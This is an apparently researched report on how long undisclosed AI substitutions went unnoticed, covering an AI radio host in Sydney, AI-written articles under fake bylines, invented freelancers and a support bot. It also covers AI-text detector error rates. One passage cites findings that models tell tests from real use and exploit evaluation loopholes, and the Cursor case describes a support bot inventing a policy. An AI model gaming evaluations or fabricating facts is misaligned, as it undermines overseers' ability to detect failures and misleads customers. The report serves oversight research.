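# How long undisclosed AI substitutions go unnoticed, and what detection delay means for oversight

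## What counts as an unnoticed substitution, and how the delay is measured

An undisclosed substitution occurs when an AI system does work that its recipients believe a human is doing, and nobody tells them otherwise. Examples have appeared in radio presenting, freelance writing, customer support and scientific peer review since language models and synthetic voices became cheap, and some lasted for months. Detection latency is roughly how long it takes someone to find out.

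A chatbot that introduces itself as a chatbot is not a substitution in this sense, even if it does the job badly, because it discloses what it is. A spam filter isn't one either, because nobody thinks a person is sorting their mail. Substitution is also distinct from rule-breaking. A company may put a model behind a human name without breaching any law or contract, and Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a student can be the author of an essay and still have used forbidden help.

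### Who is in the dark

Often only the audience is unaware of the substitution. The organisation installed the AI itself and its managers know, as when the Sydney radio station CADA gave its weekday show to a synthetic host named Thy. This kind of concealment tends to leave evidence inside the organisation, such as a contract with a software vendor, an invoice, or colleagues who have never met the new hire. Any of these can serve as a provenance clue, which is evidence about who made the work rather than evidence in the work itself.

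In other cases, a contributor knows about the substitution but the organisation does not, as when a freelancer sends an editor a generated article or a researcher submits a generated paper. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, encountered this in its position paper track, which required substantially human-written text and a statement of how the authors had used AI. The chairs rejected 22 papers because detection software flagged at least half of the text and the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. One person can keep this kind of secret, so there is little evidence to follow, but the organisation has its own reasons to investigate.

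Researchers also stage substitutions by giving AI work to people who expect human work and waiting to see who notices. Only the person running the test knows about the substitution, and that person knows exactly when it began, which people investigating a real case rarely do. This differs from the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with unseen respondents and tries to pick out the machine. Turing's interrogator knows that a machine may be present and can base each question on the last answer, whereas a radio listener has had no warning and mostly just listens.

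### Four dates, several delays

Onset is the day the AI began doing the work. Suspicion begins when someone first doubts that a human is doing it, confirmation occurs when someone establishes that an AI is doing it, and disclosure occurs when someone tells the people affected. Strictly defined, detection latency is the time from onset to the first confirmation by someone who had not been told.

Suppose a furniture shop answers customer email under the name Dana, and on 3 March a language model replaces the employee who wrote the replies. On 12 May a customer posts on a forum that Dana answered a long complaint in 40 seconds at three in the morning. On 30 June the same customer finds a software company's web page describing how its model handles the shop's email. The shop writes to its customers about the change on 1 September.

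| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Onset to suspicion | 70 days |
| Onset to confirmation (detection latency) | 119 days |
| Onset to disclosure | 182 days |

A newspaper could print any of these figures as the time the substitution went unnoticed, though the longest is more than twice the shortest. None of them measures the delay for a customer who first wrote to Dana on 20 June and learned the truth from the shop's letter 73 days later.

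The onset is the hardest date to establish because outsiders usually cannot see it. If the customer on the forum dates it from the oldest machine-written reply in her inbox, which arrived on 14 April, she calculates a delay of 77 days, when the true delay is 119. The Carpet's *Meet Thy*, the blog post that first raised doubts about the CADA host in public, could not give a start date for the show because the station had never announced its new presenter. A retrospective scan, which searches stored records for events that nobody noticed at the time, can sometimes recover the date.

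The latency of some substitutions can't be measured. If the shop had admitted the substitution on 1 June, before anyone confirmed it, there would have been no discovery, and we would know only that the latency would have been longer than 90 days. Substitutions that nobody has found yet are missing from the record, so collections of known cases overrepresent the ones that someone noticed.

### Detectors and their two kinds of error

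Where the work is text, much of the evidence comes from AI-text detectors, software that estimates from the finished words alone whether a language model wrote a passage. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial products, GPTZero measures how predictable the wording is and how much that predictability varies between passages, while Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on examples. Schnell shows that the accuracy of every such method is limited, because some texts could have come from either a person or a model, and even an ideal detector must sometimes guess wrong on those. If human and machine texts are equally common, the lowest possible average error is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of text are on a scale from 0 to 1. The best detector does no better than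 a coin toss at TV = 0 and errs 5% of the time at TV = 0.9. Zero error requires TV = 1, which would mean that the model could never produce a text that a human might write.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a check catches. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) uses its complement, the false-negative rate, which is the share of AI text that a detector passes as human. A detector's sensitivity depends on how the text was produced. Epoch AI gave three detectors 297 passages that leading models had written from a few-word prompt, and no detector missed more than two. In another 297 passages, the same models imitated a particular author's style after seeing five samples. Pangram missed 30 of these, GPTZero 32 and Originality.ai 53, and each missed roughly a quarter or more of the imitated scientific prose. Outside the laboratory, sensitivity is often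 unknowable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) gives no estimate of missed cases among real applicants because nobody has a list of who used AI. One way around this is a planted marker, a hidden signal placed in advance that reveals AI use at a known rate.

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a check wrongly flags. It is easier to measure, since anything written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is very probably human work, but it is easy to misread. Schnell imagines 10,000 essays, 1% of them AI-generated, and a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so a flagged essay has only about a 16% chance of being AI-generated. If half the essays are AI-generated, the same detector's flags are right 95% of the time. How serious the problem is depends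 on the product. In a 2023 experiment described by Schnell, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. According to The Decoder, Pangram's own benchmarks for its latest version show 99.66% of AI text caught and 0.0041% of human text flagged. At those rates, Schnell's 10,000 essays would yield about 100 correct flags and, on average, less than one false one. But benchmarks can understate false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that detectors with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark text exceeded that rate on ordinary web pages.

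On the timeline, a flag from a detector counts as a suspicion. How close it comes to a confirmation depends on the detector's false-positive rate and on how common AI text is among the texts being checked. Even a correct flag shows only that a model probably produced some of the words, not how much of the job the AI did.

### Doing the whole job or part of it

Reports of substitutions often don't make clear how much of the work the AI did. An "AI radio host" might be a system that chooses the topics, writes the links and speaks them, or a synthetic voice reading lines that an employee typed. The Carpet's *Radio's Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed* describes Thy as the second kind. Listeners were misled about the voice either way, but in the second arrangement a person still decided every sentence, so fewer errors could go unnoticed.

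Written work has more gradations. *Unibuc* (2026), an entry in a detection competition, sorts texts into six classes:

- fully human-written
- begun by a human and continued by a machine
- written by a human and polished by a machine
- written by a machine and then disguised as human
- written by a machine and edited by a human
- mixed so deeply that no clear boundary remains

Most real co-writing seems to fall near the end of that list. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write with and without a language model while software logged every edit. In the 362 texts they kept, the model supplied about half the words on average, and authorship switched between person and machine about 23 times per text.

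Labeling a partly machine-written document as either AI or human requires a threshold, the share of machine-written words at which the whole document counts as AI. A text that is 30% machine-written counts as AI if the threshold is 10% and as human if it is 50%. When Dycke and colleagues moved the threshold between those two values, one detector's F1 score shifted by 0.07 on one collection of texts and by as much as 0.8 on another. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. Many studies never state their threshold, even though it can determine whether a detector looks good or useless.

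Detectors do worse when a policy depends on what the writer asked the AI to do. GPTZero and Pangram scored about 0.25 under a rule that allowed only language polishing, compared with more than 0.9 at identifying mostly machine-written documents. This may be partly because AI-edited text differs from AI-generated text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares 45,000 human and generated texts with about 273,000 AI-edited ones. Full generation raised vocabulary variety and entropy, a measure of unpredictability, while editing raised variety only slightly and lowered entropy.

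Scores also depend on how much text a detector analyzes at once. Pangram splits a document into windows of around 250 to 350 words, flags each window to which it assigns a probability above 0.75, and reports the percentage of text in flagged windows. A score of 100% therefore means that every window was flagged, but each could still contain a good deal of human writing. When the NeurIPS chairs reran their submissions with windows of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Some of that drop came from lost sensitivity, since only seven of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT still scored that high. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that the detector classified a section of about 300 words from one of his essays as entirely AI-written, but classified the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as entirely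 human.

Detectors can miss small AI contributions. In a trial on ten passages, the NeurIPS chairs found that Pangram never flagged text when a model had completed 20% or less of it. That was acceptable for a conference that permits copy-editing with AI, but it would not be for an employer that bans AI entirely.

Regulators have also struggled to classify content by how much AI contributed. The first draft of the European Union's code of practice on labelling AI content sorted material into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final version of June 2026 dropped that distinction, though it offers separate optional icons for generated and modified content.

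Partial substitution makes the onset hard to date. If a columnist has a model fix her grammar in January, draft her outlines in March and write whole columns from June, an editor who finds out in July could put the delay at about one, four or six months. Delays from different cases are comparable only if the onset marks the same degree of substitution in each.

### Why the delay matters

Errors made between onset and discovery go uncorrected. If the furniture shop's model sends 400 replies a day and misstates the refund rules in 2% of them, it misinforms eight customers a day, or 952 over the 119 days before confirmation. Customers who believe an employee looked at their case have less reason to ask for a second opinion, so the concealment weakens an ordinary check. At a steady error rate, the harm grows in proportion to the delay, so halving the delay prevents as much harm as halving the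 error rate.

The same calculation applies to AI systems that nobody mistakes for people, with the onset being the day an unwanted behaviour began. The worrying case is a silent failure, which sets off no alert and comes to light only through an audit, a complaint or later harm. Testing before release catches some of these failures. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that such testing has become harder to do reliably, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. If testing catches fewer problems, oversight depends more on how quickly someone notices the rest after deployment.

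Does the length of the delay depend on the quality of the imitation, the number of people in a position to look, their reasons for looking, or clues outside the work itself? And what do the recorded delays imply for monitoring capable AI models, which may fail in very different ways from an AI radio host?

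## Cases in which the organisation itself put in the AI

When a company puts an AI to work under a human name, some of its staff know from the first day, which should make the secret hard to keep. In the recorded cases, the secret lasted from a few days to five months or more. It usually came out when an outsider tried to look up the person supposedly doing the work.

### Thy, a radio host in Sydney

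CADA, a youth station in western Sydney, belongs to ARN Media, one of Australia's largest radio companies. Its programme *Workdays with Thy* ran from 11am to 3pm on weekdays. The show had been on CADA's website since November 2024 and reached at least 72,000 people, according to Australian Financial Review figures repeated in GovTech's *How long did an Australian radio station use an AI host*. Unmade's *BotW*, a media newsletter, gives 75,000 for the first ratings period of 2025, counting everyone in Sydney who tuned in to the slot at any point in the working week.

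As far as anyone has reported, none of those listeners raised the alarm. The investigation began when Stephanie Coombes, who writes The Carpet, got a tip that the presenter did not exist. Coombes had been ARN's director of podcast content, so she knew what the industry usually does when it hires a presenter and could ask people who worked there.

Coombes mostly found gaps in the information that would normally exist about a presenter. Thy had no surname or biography, while the pages for CADA's breakfast and drive presenters had several paragraphs about their careers. She had no social media accounts, though a radio presenter's following helps to set her pay. An image search found her one photograph only on two company websites. There had been no announcement of her hiring, though radio companies send out a press release for almost any hire. Several people at ARN told Coombes they had never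 heard of Thy. Nobody had welcomed her on the staff message board, and the intranet had no name or email address for her.

Coombes learned less from listening to the show. Thy did not speak on the Friday when Coombes tuned in, and recordings on Flashback, an archiving tool, showed that Thy had been silent for a fortnight. Before that, a rather mechanical female voice had announced upcoming songs just before the top of the hour, without giving a name. The voice introduced "old school Beyonce" on the 25th and "old school David Guetta" on the 26th. Coombes removed as much of the music as she could and compared the two clips, and the voice sounded identical in both.

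Those clips were the only real evidence from the broadcast itself, and they were weaker evidence than they seemed. Radio is already full of artifice, as Unmade points out, and stations record links and even whole shows in advance. An editor could have pasted one recording of "old school" into two announcements. The gaps in the staff records were harder to explain away, though Coombes still allowed a slim chance that Thy was a shy employee, or one person's voice paired with another's picture.

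She published her doubts on Monday 14 April 2025. Afterwards one source told her that the photograph showed a real employee who did not work on air, and another confirmed that ARN compiled the voice tracks with AI. A couple of other outlets had also looked into Thy, but ARN was apparently good at obscuring the truth. The Carpet credits Sam Buckingham-Jones of the Australian Financial Review with finally getting the story confirmed, and his article appeared on Thursday 17 April. ARN said it had been trialling AI audio tools with the voice of a team member. Lee (2025), in *'Tokenistic and backwards'*, adds that the company insisted the employee, who worked in the finance department, really was named Thy and that the photograph and cloned voice were both hers.

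Most news reports say the show ran for six months before its use of AI became known in mid-April. That would mean it started in mid-October, but the web page dates only from November. The reports may have rounded the figure, or the trial may have begun before the page went up. If the trial began in November, ARN confirmed the use of AI 138 to 167 days later, or four and a half to five and a half months.

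Coombes had heard a rumour about the substitution, so she did not discover it independently. Nobody seems to have detected it just by listening to the radio. The 138 to 167 days therefore measure how long the secret took to leak, and an unprompted listener might have needed much longer.

Thy gave listeners very little to judge by. If the voice spoke once an hour, someone who sat through the whole show heard four short announcements. Thy's job was to announce songs, which left little room for a revealing mistake, particularly if people wrote the words. Accounts differ on whether they did. Coombes says people typed the scripts, but she partly infers this from ElevenLabs's voice-cloning software, which converts text to speech. A language model could have supplied the text. Lee separately supports her account by mentioning staff whose task was to write Thy's script. However, radioinfo, a radio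 trade site, reports that AI generated the content of each voice break as well as the voice, and ElevenLabs advertises the show as a "fully-automated listening experience". Typed scripts seem likelier, because ElevenLabs, as the vendor, has an obvious interest in calling the show automated.

ARN's ratings would not have alerted it to any suspicion. CADA gained 14,000 listeners and had its second-best result ever in Sydney in the survey period that ended just before the news broke, according to WorldDAB's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025). Most of the new listeners were aged 18 to 24, the station's target audience. Thy's own slot did less well in the survey before that, with an audience of 75,000, down from 93,000 in the same period a year earlier, before she arrived.

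Neither result is strong evidence of whether people believed Thy was real, because anyone who tunes in for hip hop can ignore the host. A listener who doesn't much care whether the host is real also has no reason to check. Exposure didn't drive the audience away. In November 2025, seven months later, Thy was still on air and the station's cumulative Sydney audience had risen to 151,000, as WorldDAB's *New heights for CADA in Sydney* (2025) reports.

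Listeners who missed the news could easily have remained unaware that Thy was an AI. On 26 April, nine days after the Financial Review's story, heise online's *Australian radio station uses AI voice as presenter for months* (2025) found that CADA's website still presented Thy without mentioning AI. The Independent's *Australian radio station secretly used an AI host for six months* notes that no Australian broadcasting rule then required disclosure. A commercial radio code registered in 2026 now does, according to ACMA's *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* (2026). ElevenLabs' usage policy, as quoted by radioinfo, requires organisations that run AI agents on its services to disclose this clearly, but it isn't obvious that a host reading scripted links counts as an agent.

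Other stations have told their audiences much sooner. Staff at a Swiss station that ran on cloned voices for a day say in the Reuters Institute's *The day AI clones took over a Swiss radio station* that they waited through the morning to see how people reacted, then made an announcement at noon. Off Radio Krakow in Poland was open about its AI presenters and dropped them after a week of heavy criticism. Those presenters had done much more than announce songs, including an invented interview with the dead poet Wislawa Szymborska. A manager comparing Krakow's week with Thy's five months might still conclude that it was safer not to disclose the AI.

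### Publishers and their bylines

CNET, an American technology news site, hid its AI less thoroughly than ARN did. On 11 November 2022 it published "What is a credit card charge-off?" under the byline CNET Money Staff. This was the first article in the series, according to Gizmodo's *CNET Has Been Quietly Publishing AI-Written Articles for Months*. Readers who clicked on the byline saw a drop-down note explaining that automation technology had generated the text. Few would have clicked, and Roush (2023), in *CNET is using AI to write stories*, quotes the technology site Futurism's view that the average reader would have no idea. Futurism and an online marketer named Gael Breton had made the practice public by 12 January 2023, at most 62 days after the first article.

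CNET's own note provided the clue that it was using AI. "We didn't do it in secret," the editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, told staff, according to The Verge's *CNET pauses publishing AI-written stories after disclosure controversy* (2023). "We did it quietly." The errors came out afterwards, when someone pointed out mistakes in one article and CNET's money team audited the rest. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that 41 of the 77 articles needed corrections. A few corrections were substantial, while others fixed things like incomplete company names or replaced phrases too close to somebody else's. CNET said its editors had outlined, expanded and edited every piece before publication, yet these flaws got past them and did not alert the public to the AI.

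How long the substitution went undisclosed depends on what counts as AI. A former employee told The Verge that CNET's owner, Red Ventures, had used a tool called Wordsmith for at least a year and a half. Staff nicknamed it Mortgotron because it mostly produced updates on mortgage rates. If Wordsmith counts, readers of those updates went uninformed for at least that long. But refreshing the figures in a daily template is a much smaller job than drafting an explainer, so the explainers' 62 days is the fairer figure to compare with the other cases. Another Red Ventures site, Bankrate, ran an article under a human byline in May 2022 and later changed the author to an AI without changing the text, which suggests a delay of about eight months there.

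CNET's owner also learned from the half-hidden note that disclosure can attract unwanted attention. Futurism later obtained Slack messages in which the search optimisation director, Jake Gronsky, complained that CNET and Bankrate had "gained a ton of unnecessary attention for their AI Content disclosure". If a small disclosure is enough to expose a publisher's use of AI, other publishers may choose to disclose nothing.

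Sports Illustrated's product reviewers had no such note, and their biographies were invented. In November 2023, Futurism reported that one reviewer, Drew Ortiz, had a biography about camping and his parents' farm but no social media presence or publishing history elsewhere. It found his portrait for sale on a website that sells AI-generated headshots (excerpted in RealClearInvestigations' *Sports Illustrated Published Articles by Fake AI-Generated Writers*, 2023). PBS's *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI-generated stories, photos and authors* reports that every author with such a portrait disappeared from the site after Futurism questioned the magazine.

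Whether an AI also wrote the reviews is in dispute. The publisher, Arena Group, said they came from a supplier called AdVon Commerce, which had assured it that humans wrote and edited them all under pen names. *AI in journalism*, a running list of such incidents in the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that two people told Futurism otherwise (Tobitt, 2026). Futurism then spent months interviewing AdVon's current and former workers and obtaining its internal documents. According to an extract on downes.ca, AdVon disputed the claim about the text but not those about the fake names or generated portraits. The detection delay cannot be calculated because the authorship is disputed and there is no firm start date. The case is still included because readers thought a man called Drew Ortiz had tested the products.

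Ventures Media, which publishes the Belgian editions of Elle, Marie Claire and Forbes, among others, ran AI-generated articles under invented bylines in several magazines. The Flemish public broadcaster VRT exposed the practice in June 2025, and the European Broadcasting Union's *Fact-Check Dispatch* credits its fact-checkers Tom Buytaert, Bram Vandendriessche and Daan Nicolay. They found that two fictitious journalists, Marta Peeters and Sophie Vermeulen, had bylines on more than half of Elle's online articles from March to May. At a sister title, Psychologies, someone called Femke was credited with 44 of the 46 articles that went online in June. Vermeulen's portrait came from a website that generates faces of people who don't exist, according to The Brussels Times' *Flemish broadcaster discovers massive AI use in popular magazines*. *De impact van generatieve AI op het journalistieke beroep*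 (2025), on the Belgian journalists' association's site journalist.be, puts the number of generated articles in the hundreds.

Ventures called this a limited test. One of its executives told VRT that AI had created the articles entirely and that no editor had reviewed them. In a disclaimer added afterwards, the company said its editorial team had reviewed and edited them. Unless someone later edited the whole backlog, one of those statements is wrong. The substitution began in March 2025 at the latest, and may have begun earlier at Marie Claire, where VRT counted nearly half of the articles since January under a single invented name, Claire De Wilde. The detection delay was therefore about three months or more. The volume of articles seems to have alerted no one, even at Marie Claire, where so many appeared under one name.

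Futurism reported in September 2026 that Brown Brothers Media, a company that buys up websites, had laid off dozens of writers at sites including Veg Out and Space Daily and in effect replaced them with generative AI. Justin Brown told Futurism that until May 2026 the publications had used bylines that identified no real person, some with false credentials. He said the company then stopped and began removing or correcting the old articles. If so, the invented bylines ended about four months before Futurism reported them. According to Tobitt, Futurism found that what looked like fully generated articles were still appearing under names such as "Space Daily Editorial Team", even when they were personal essays.

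A Space Daily article from April 2026 opened with a chatbot's reply to its instructions, saying that it had its sources and would now write the piece. Although the clue was obvious, it apparently drew no public attention until Futurism found it. When a similar remark appeared in a Telegraph story about Donald Trump on 13 May, the paragraph was removed shortly after publication. The Telegraph has editors and a large readership who look closely at a story like that, whereas a site that publishes mainly to collect clicks may have almost no attentive readers.

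Of the publishers, Clickout Media, a search optimisation agency, had its AI substitution go unnoticed for the shortest time. In the months before February 2026 it had taken over three gaming sites, The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider. That month Press Gazette reported that the sites had dismissed staff in recent days, with perhaps 20 jobs lost in all, and replaced them with AI writers that had fake pictures and biographies. Stories about casinos began to fill the pages. The substitution probably came to light quickly because regular readers of a gaming site would notice casino articles even without suspecting AI, and the dismissed writers had followers who would wonder where they had gone.

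These publishers also had one fewer person who might complain, because they used made-up people or a generic byline instead of a real reporter's name. By contrast, Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter for The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, was on her honeymoon when its website, Cleveland.com, ran a story under her name that she had neither written nor reviewed, and she complained publicly the following week. The site said it had added her byline in error and reassigned the story to its Express Desk, which uses AI tools to help produce articles.

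### Customer support

Customer support seems the easiest place to use a model under a human name, since the customer sees only text. In April 2025, a support agent called Sam at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, told customers about a company policy that did not exist. They objected, and Sam turned out to be a language model. The detection delay can't be calculated without a start date for Sam.

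Unlike the clues in the publishing cases, the clue here was a mistake in the work itself, so nobody needed to look for Sam's biography. The mistake affected paying customers, who had a reason to question the answer, and the company could tell them at once that it was false. Readers rarely have that much at stake when an article about credit cards contains a wrong figure.

A support agent that makes no costly mistakes could probably go unnoticed for far longer. Most customers write only once or twice, so they never collect enough messages for a repeated phrase or an impossibly fast reply to stand out. Human agents also paste stock answers, so stiff wording is poor evidence of AI. Coombes could go back through old broadcasts and VRT could count bylines, but outsiders cannot review a company's support emails, which sit in thousands of private inboxes. The number of AI support agents caught is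 therefore probably a poor guide to the number in use.

### What the insiders did

Somebody inside each of these organisations knew about the AI, but only Thy's case clearly began with a tip-off. Coombes did not say whether the tip came from inside ARN. It may well have, since radioinfo reported that the show had been the subject of "internal whispers" for a while. At CNET and Cursor, the discovery began with outsiders. VRT's fact-checkers described problems that anyone could have seen in the writers' profiles. An anonymous person who had helped create the Sports Illustrated content spoke to Futurism, but it is unclear whether that person led reporters to the story or only confirmed it. Tobitt credits no informant at Brown Brothers Media or Clickout, although both companies had dismissed writers who had good reason to talk.

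Insiders contributed more once a story was out, since confirming something public is less risky than being the one who reveals it. Two sources supplied details about Thy after Coombes's first post. Current and former staff told The Verge about Mortgotron a week after Futurism's report on CNET, and AdVon's workers helped Futurism after the first article about Sports Illustrated.

Staff who knew about the AI had reason to fear speaking up. The Sports Illustrated source asked for anonymity to avoid professional repercussions. ARN had recently made dozens of people redundant, and CNET had been through several rounds of layoffs. "Everyone at CNET is more afraid of Red Ventures than they are of AI," a former employee told The Verge. Rae Hodge, a senior editor at CNET, did object, in a goodbye email to hundreds of colleagues on her last day. She wrote that unattributed AI text, with errors that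 could harm readers, was going out in a cybersecurity newsletter.

Many colleagues also had little to leak. People outside CNET's small money team knew few details about the tools, and some could not tell which articles a colleague had written. One former employee said, "Sometimes the Money writers write like they're bots, too." Management told staff in the autumn of 2022 that AI would write some articles, but several had already appeared on other Red Ventures sites by then. ARN employees who had never heard of Thy could have reported only that fact. The number of people able to expose a substitution can therefore be much smaller than the number of employees.

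If everyone who knows about the substitution is complicit, the chance of exposure from inside can be zero. Harrison Dupré, a Futurism writer, describes the South Florida Standard, a supposedly independent local news site whose entire staff was fictitious. It took outside journalists, from The Florida Trib and the podcast *Question Everything*, to expose the site.

### The delays side by side

Only the CNET case has a start date known to the day, because its articles are dated. An asterisk in the table marks an uncertain start date, which makes the delay a range, a minimum or a rough estimate. Each delay ends at the first public confirmation or exposé.

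| Case | AI work began | Exposed | Delay | Main clue | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thy, CADA | November 2024* | 17 April 2025 | 138–167 days | Tip-off, then no biography or staff record | Coombes, then the Australian Financial Review |
| CNET | 11 November 2022 | By 12 January 2023 | At most 62 days | Note behind the byline | Breton and Futurism |
| Sports Illustrated | Unknown* (AI text disputed) | November 2023 | Unknown | Portrait on sale online | Futurism |
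| Ventures Media | By March 2025* | June 2025 | About three months or more | Untraceable authors | VRT |
| Brown Brothers Media | By April 2026* | September 2026 | At least four months | Invented bylines, leftover chatbot text | Futurism |
| Clickout Media | About February 2026* | February 2026 | Probably days or weeks | Fake writers in place of dismissed staff | Press Gazette |
| Sam, Cursor | Unknown* | April 2025 | Unknown | Invented policy | Customers |

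Reports like these are good evidence of how a substitution was exposed, because journalists usually describe the clue in detail, but they are much weaker evidence of who noticed first. A listener who thought Thy sounded odd and changed the station left no record, so many people may have been suspicious before anyone published a suspicion. The seven cases also cannot establish a typical delay, because they exclude substitutions that nobody has discovered. They lean towards media companies, whose output is public and whose rivals employ reporters.

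Within those limits, most of the delay in these cases came before anyone had put a specific question to the company in public. ARN confirmed the substitution three days after Coombes's post, when the AI had already been on air for months. The supposed authors disappeared from Sports Illustrated once Futurism asked about them, and Ventures Media renamed its writers after VRT first made contact. Asking did not always work at once, as ARN had earlier put off other journalists. The questions that worked were mostly about the supposed person: where she had worked before, why her colleagues had never met her, and why his face was for sale.

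## Cases in which a contributor passed off AI work to the organisation

A publisher that buys an article from a freelancer often knows no more than its readers about how the freelancer wrote it. But it has more ways to find out, because its editors exchange emails with the writer and can ask for the phone numbers of the people quoted, and it has to pay the writer. In two of the quickest discoveries, the payment details were the first thing that looked wrong.

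### One freelancer, six outlets

From April 2025, at least six British and American publications ran articles by a freelancer who called herself Margaux Blanchard. In *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, Tobitt (2025) reports finding no trace of a journalist by that name, or of many of the people quoted in the articles.

In May, Wired published a feature by Blanchard about couples who held their weddings inside games such as Minecraft. Mashable and Fast Company both followed it up, apparently without suspecting anything. Wired later published a post explaining how it found out, which Tobitt quotes at length in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. The editing had gone smoothly, and Blanchard had answered notes promptly. After publication, though, she could not supply the details that Wired's payment system required, and she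 insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor, by then suspicious, ran the story through two AI-text detectors, which both rated it as probably human.

Wired kept investigating even though AI detectors had judged the story to be human-written. The details of the story and Blanchard's further emails persuaded the editors that it was an AI fabrication, and they withdrew it two weeks after publication. It had never had a proper fact-check or a senior editor's reading, which new contributors to Wired are generally supposed to get. An editor who trusted the detectors would have left the story up. The detectors may have been right, since Blanchard never admitted to using AI and a person could have invented the interviews unaided.

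The other five outlets kept her work online until Tobitt's publication, Press Gazette, began asking about it in August.

| Outlet | Published | Withdrawn | Time online | What prompted the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | May 2025 | May 2025 | Two weeks | Odd payment request |
| Business Insider (two essays) | April 2025 | 19 August 2025 | 111–140 days | Press Gazette's questions |
| SFGate | April 2025 | Late August 2025 | About four months | Press Gazette's report |
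| Naked Politics | May 2025 | Late August 2025 | About three months | Press Gazette's questions and report |
| Index on Censorship | Spring 2025 edition | August 2025 | Some months | Press Gazette's questions |
| Cone Magazine | Unknown | 19 August 2025 | Unknown | Press Gazette's questions |

Only Wired's two weeks is strictly a detection time, because Press Gazette alerted the other five publications. Business Insider removed its essays two and a half hours after receiving Press Gazette's question, which suggests the evidence was easy to see once somebody looked.

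Wired's payment system happened to require information that an invented person could not provide, so its quicker discovery doesn't show that it edited more carefully. Index on Censorship and Naked Politics both paid Blanchard under their own arrangements. The articles also differed in how much an editor could check. Wired's feature quoted a named wedding officiant in Chicago, whom a fact-checker could have tried to find. One of the Business Insider essays was about having a first child at 45, and a stranger's feelings about that are hard to check.

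Jacob Furedi, the editor who finally exposed Blanchard, had published nothing by her. At the start of August, she pitched his new reportage magazine, Dispatch, a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where people secretly trained in death investigation. He thought the wording sounded like ChatGPT, though the idea was otherwise perfect for him. He could find no such town. When he asked to see the public records requests she claimed to have made, she ignored the question. He accused her of fabrication on 15 August and alerted Press Gazette, which published its report six days later.

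Other editors had already turned Blanchard down. One asked for samples of her work and received two scholarly papers with her name pasted over the real authors' names. Another explained what a good pitch would contain, using a made-up interviewee as an example, and Blanchard promised to interview that person. These editors told their stories publicly only after Press Gazette's report. Wired replaced its article in May with a note that mentioned only editorial standards, and didn't explain further until about three months later. If the note had mentioned a fake author, Business Insider or SFGate could have searched for her name that day. Meanwhile, her published articles made her more convincing. One editor who rejected her early on said he might have fallen for the pitch if he had seen those bylines.

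Business Insider then went through its archive. In a memo of 2 September, the editor-in-chief told staff that the site had removed more first-person essays because of doubts about their authors' identity or truthfulness (reproduced in Roush, 2025, *Business Insider EIC*). Tobitt gives the total as 38. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Wired Retracts Article By 'AI Freelancer'*, counts 38 that week in addition to Blanchard's two. The oldest essay The Daily Beast found dated from April 2024, so it had been online for about 17 months (*Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*).

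Some of these essays contradicted each other or their own photographs. A writer called Tim Stevensen mentioned two daughters and a son in one essay and "sons" in another four months later. Another writer said she had bought a house near Houston six years earlier, but her photograph showed a new building for sale in Dallas. An editor would have had to compare several essays or search for the pictures to notice. Business Insider publishes about 70,000 articles a year, and apparently nobody did either until Press Gazette gave the site a reason to.

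It is still unclear whether AI wrote the 38 essays. The Daily Beast found plenty of odd phrases and unlikely facts in the deleted essays, but the detection software it used did not identify them as AI text. The 17 months therefore measure how long an apparently false identity lasted, and may not measure an AI substitution at all.

### An invoice in the wrong name

The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, caught its fake author much as Wired had, but sooner. It published a column about the gig economy on 7 April 2026. In *We Unknowingly Published an AI Column by a Fake Author*, opinion editor Kevin Edwards recounts that nothing about the column seemed unusual. Then the writer sent an invoice in a different name. Edwards found that the social media links in the writer's emails were dead and that the portrait was AI-generated. He dates the discovery to a Thursday, so it probably came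 two or nine days after publication.

Invoices arrive at about the time an article comes out, so a payment clue tends to expose a contributor within days of publication or not at all. If Wired and the Mississippi Free Press had missed that clue, they would have had to wait for an outsider to take an interest, as Business Insider did.

In his search, Edwards also found an editor elsewhere who had recognised the same writer's deception before publishing. As with Blanchard, someone in the trade already knew, but the next editor could find out only by searching for the writer's name. Edwards then rechecked other recent submissions, found several more that he believed were AI-generated work by fake authors, and pulled three columns he had scheduled.

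### Quotes that sounded right

The person quoted can expose an invented quote by denying it, but may do so only when a reporter asks.

Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, asked freelancers for story ideas about private health care in late September 2025. He decided to commission one from Victoria Goldiee, who said she had already interviewed several people, including Danielle Martin, a Toronto doctor. Hune-Brown then wondered why a Toronto writer had published mostly in New York and Britain, and why she had done so much reporting with no promise of pay. Martin had never heard of her. Hune-Brown noticed the pitch's formulaic wording only when he reread it after that.

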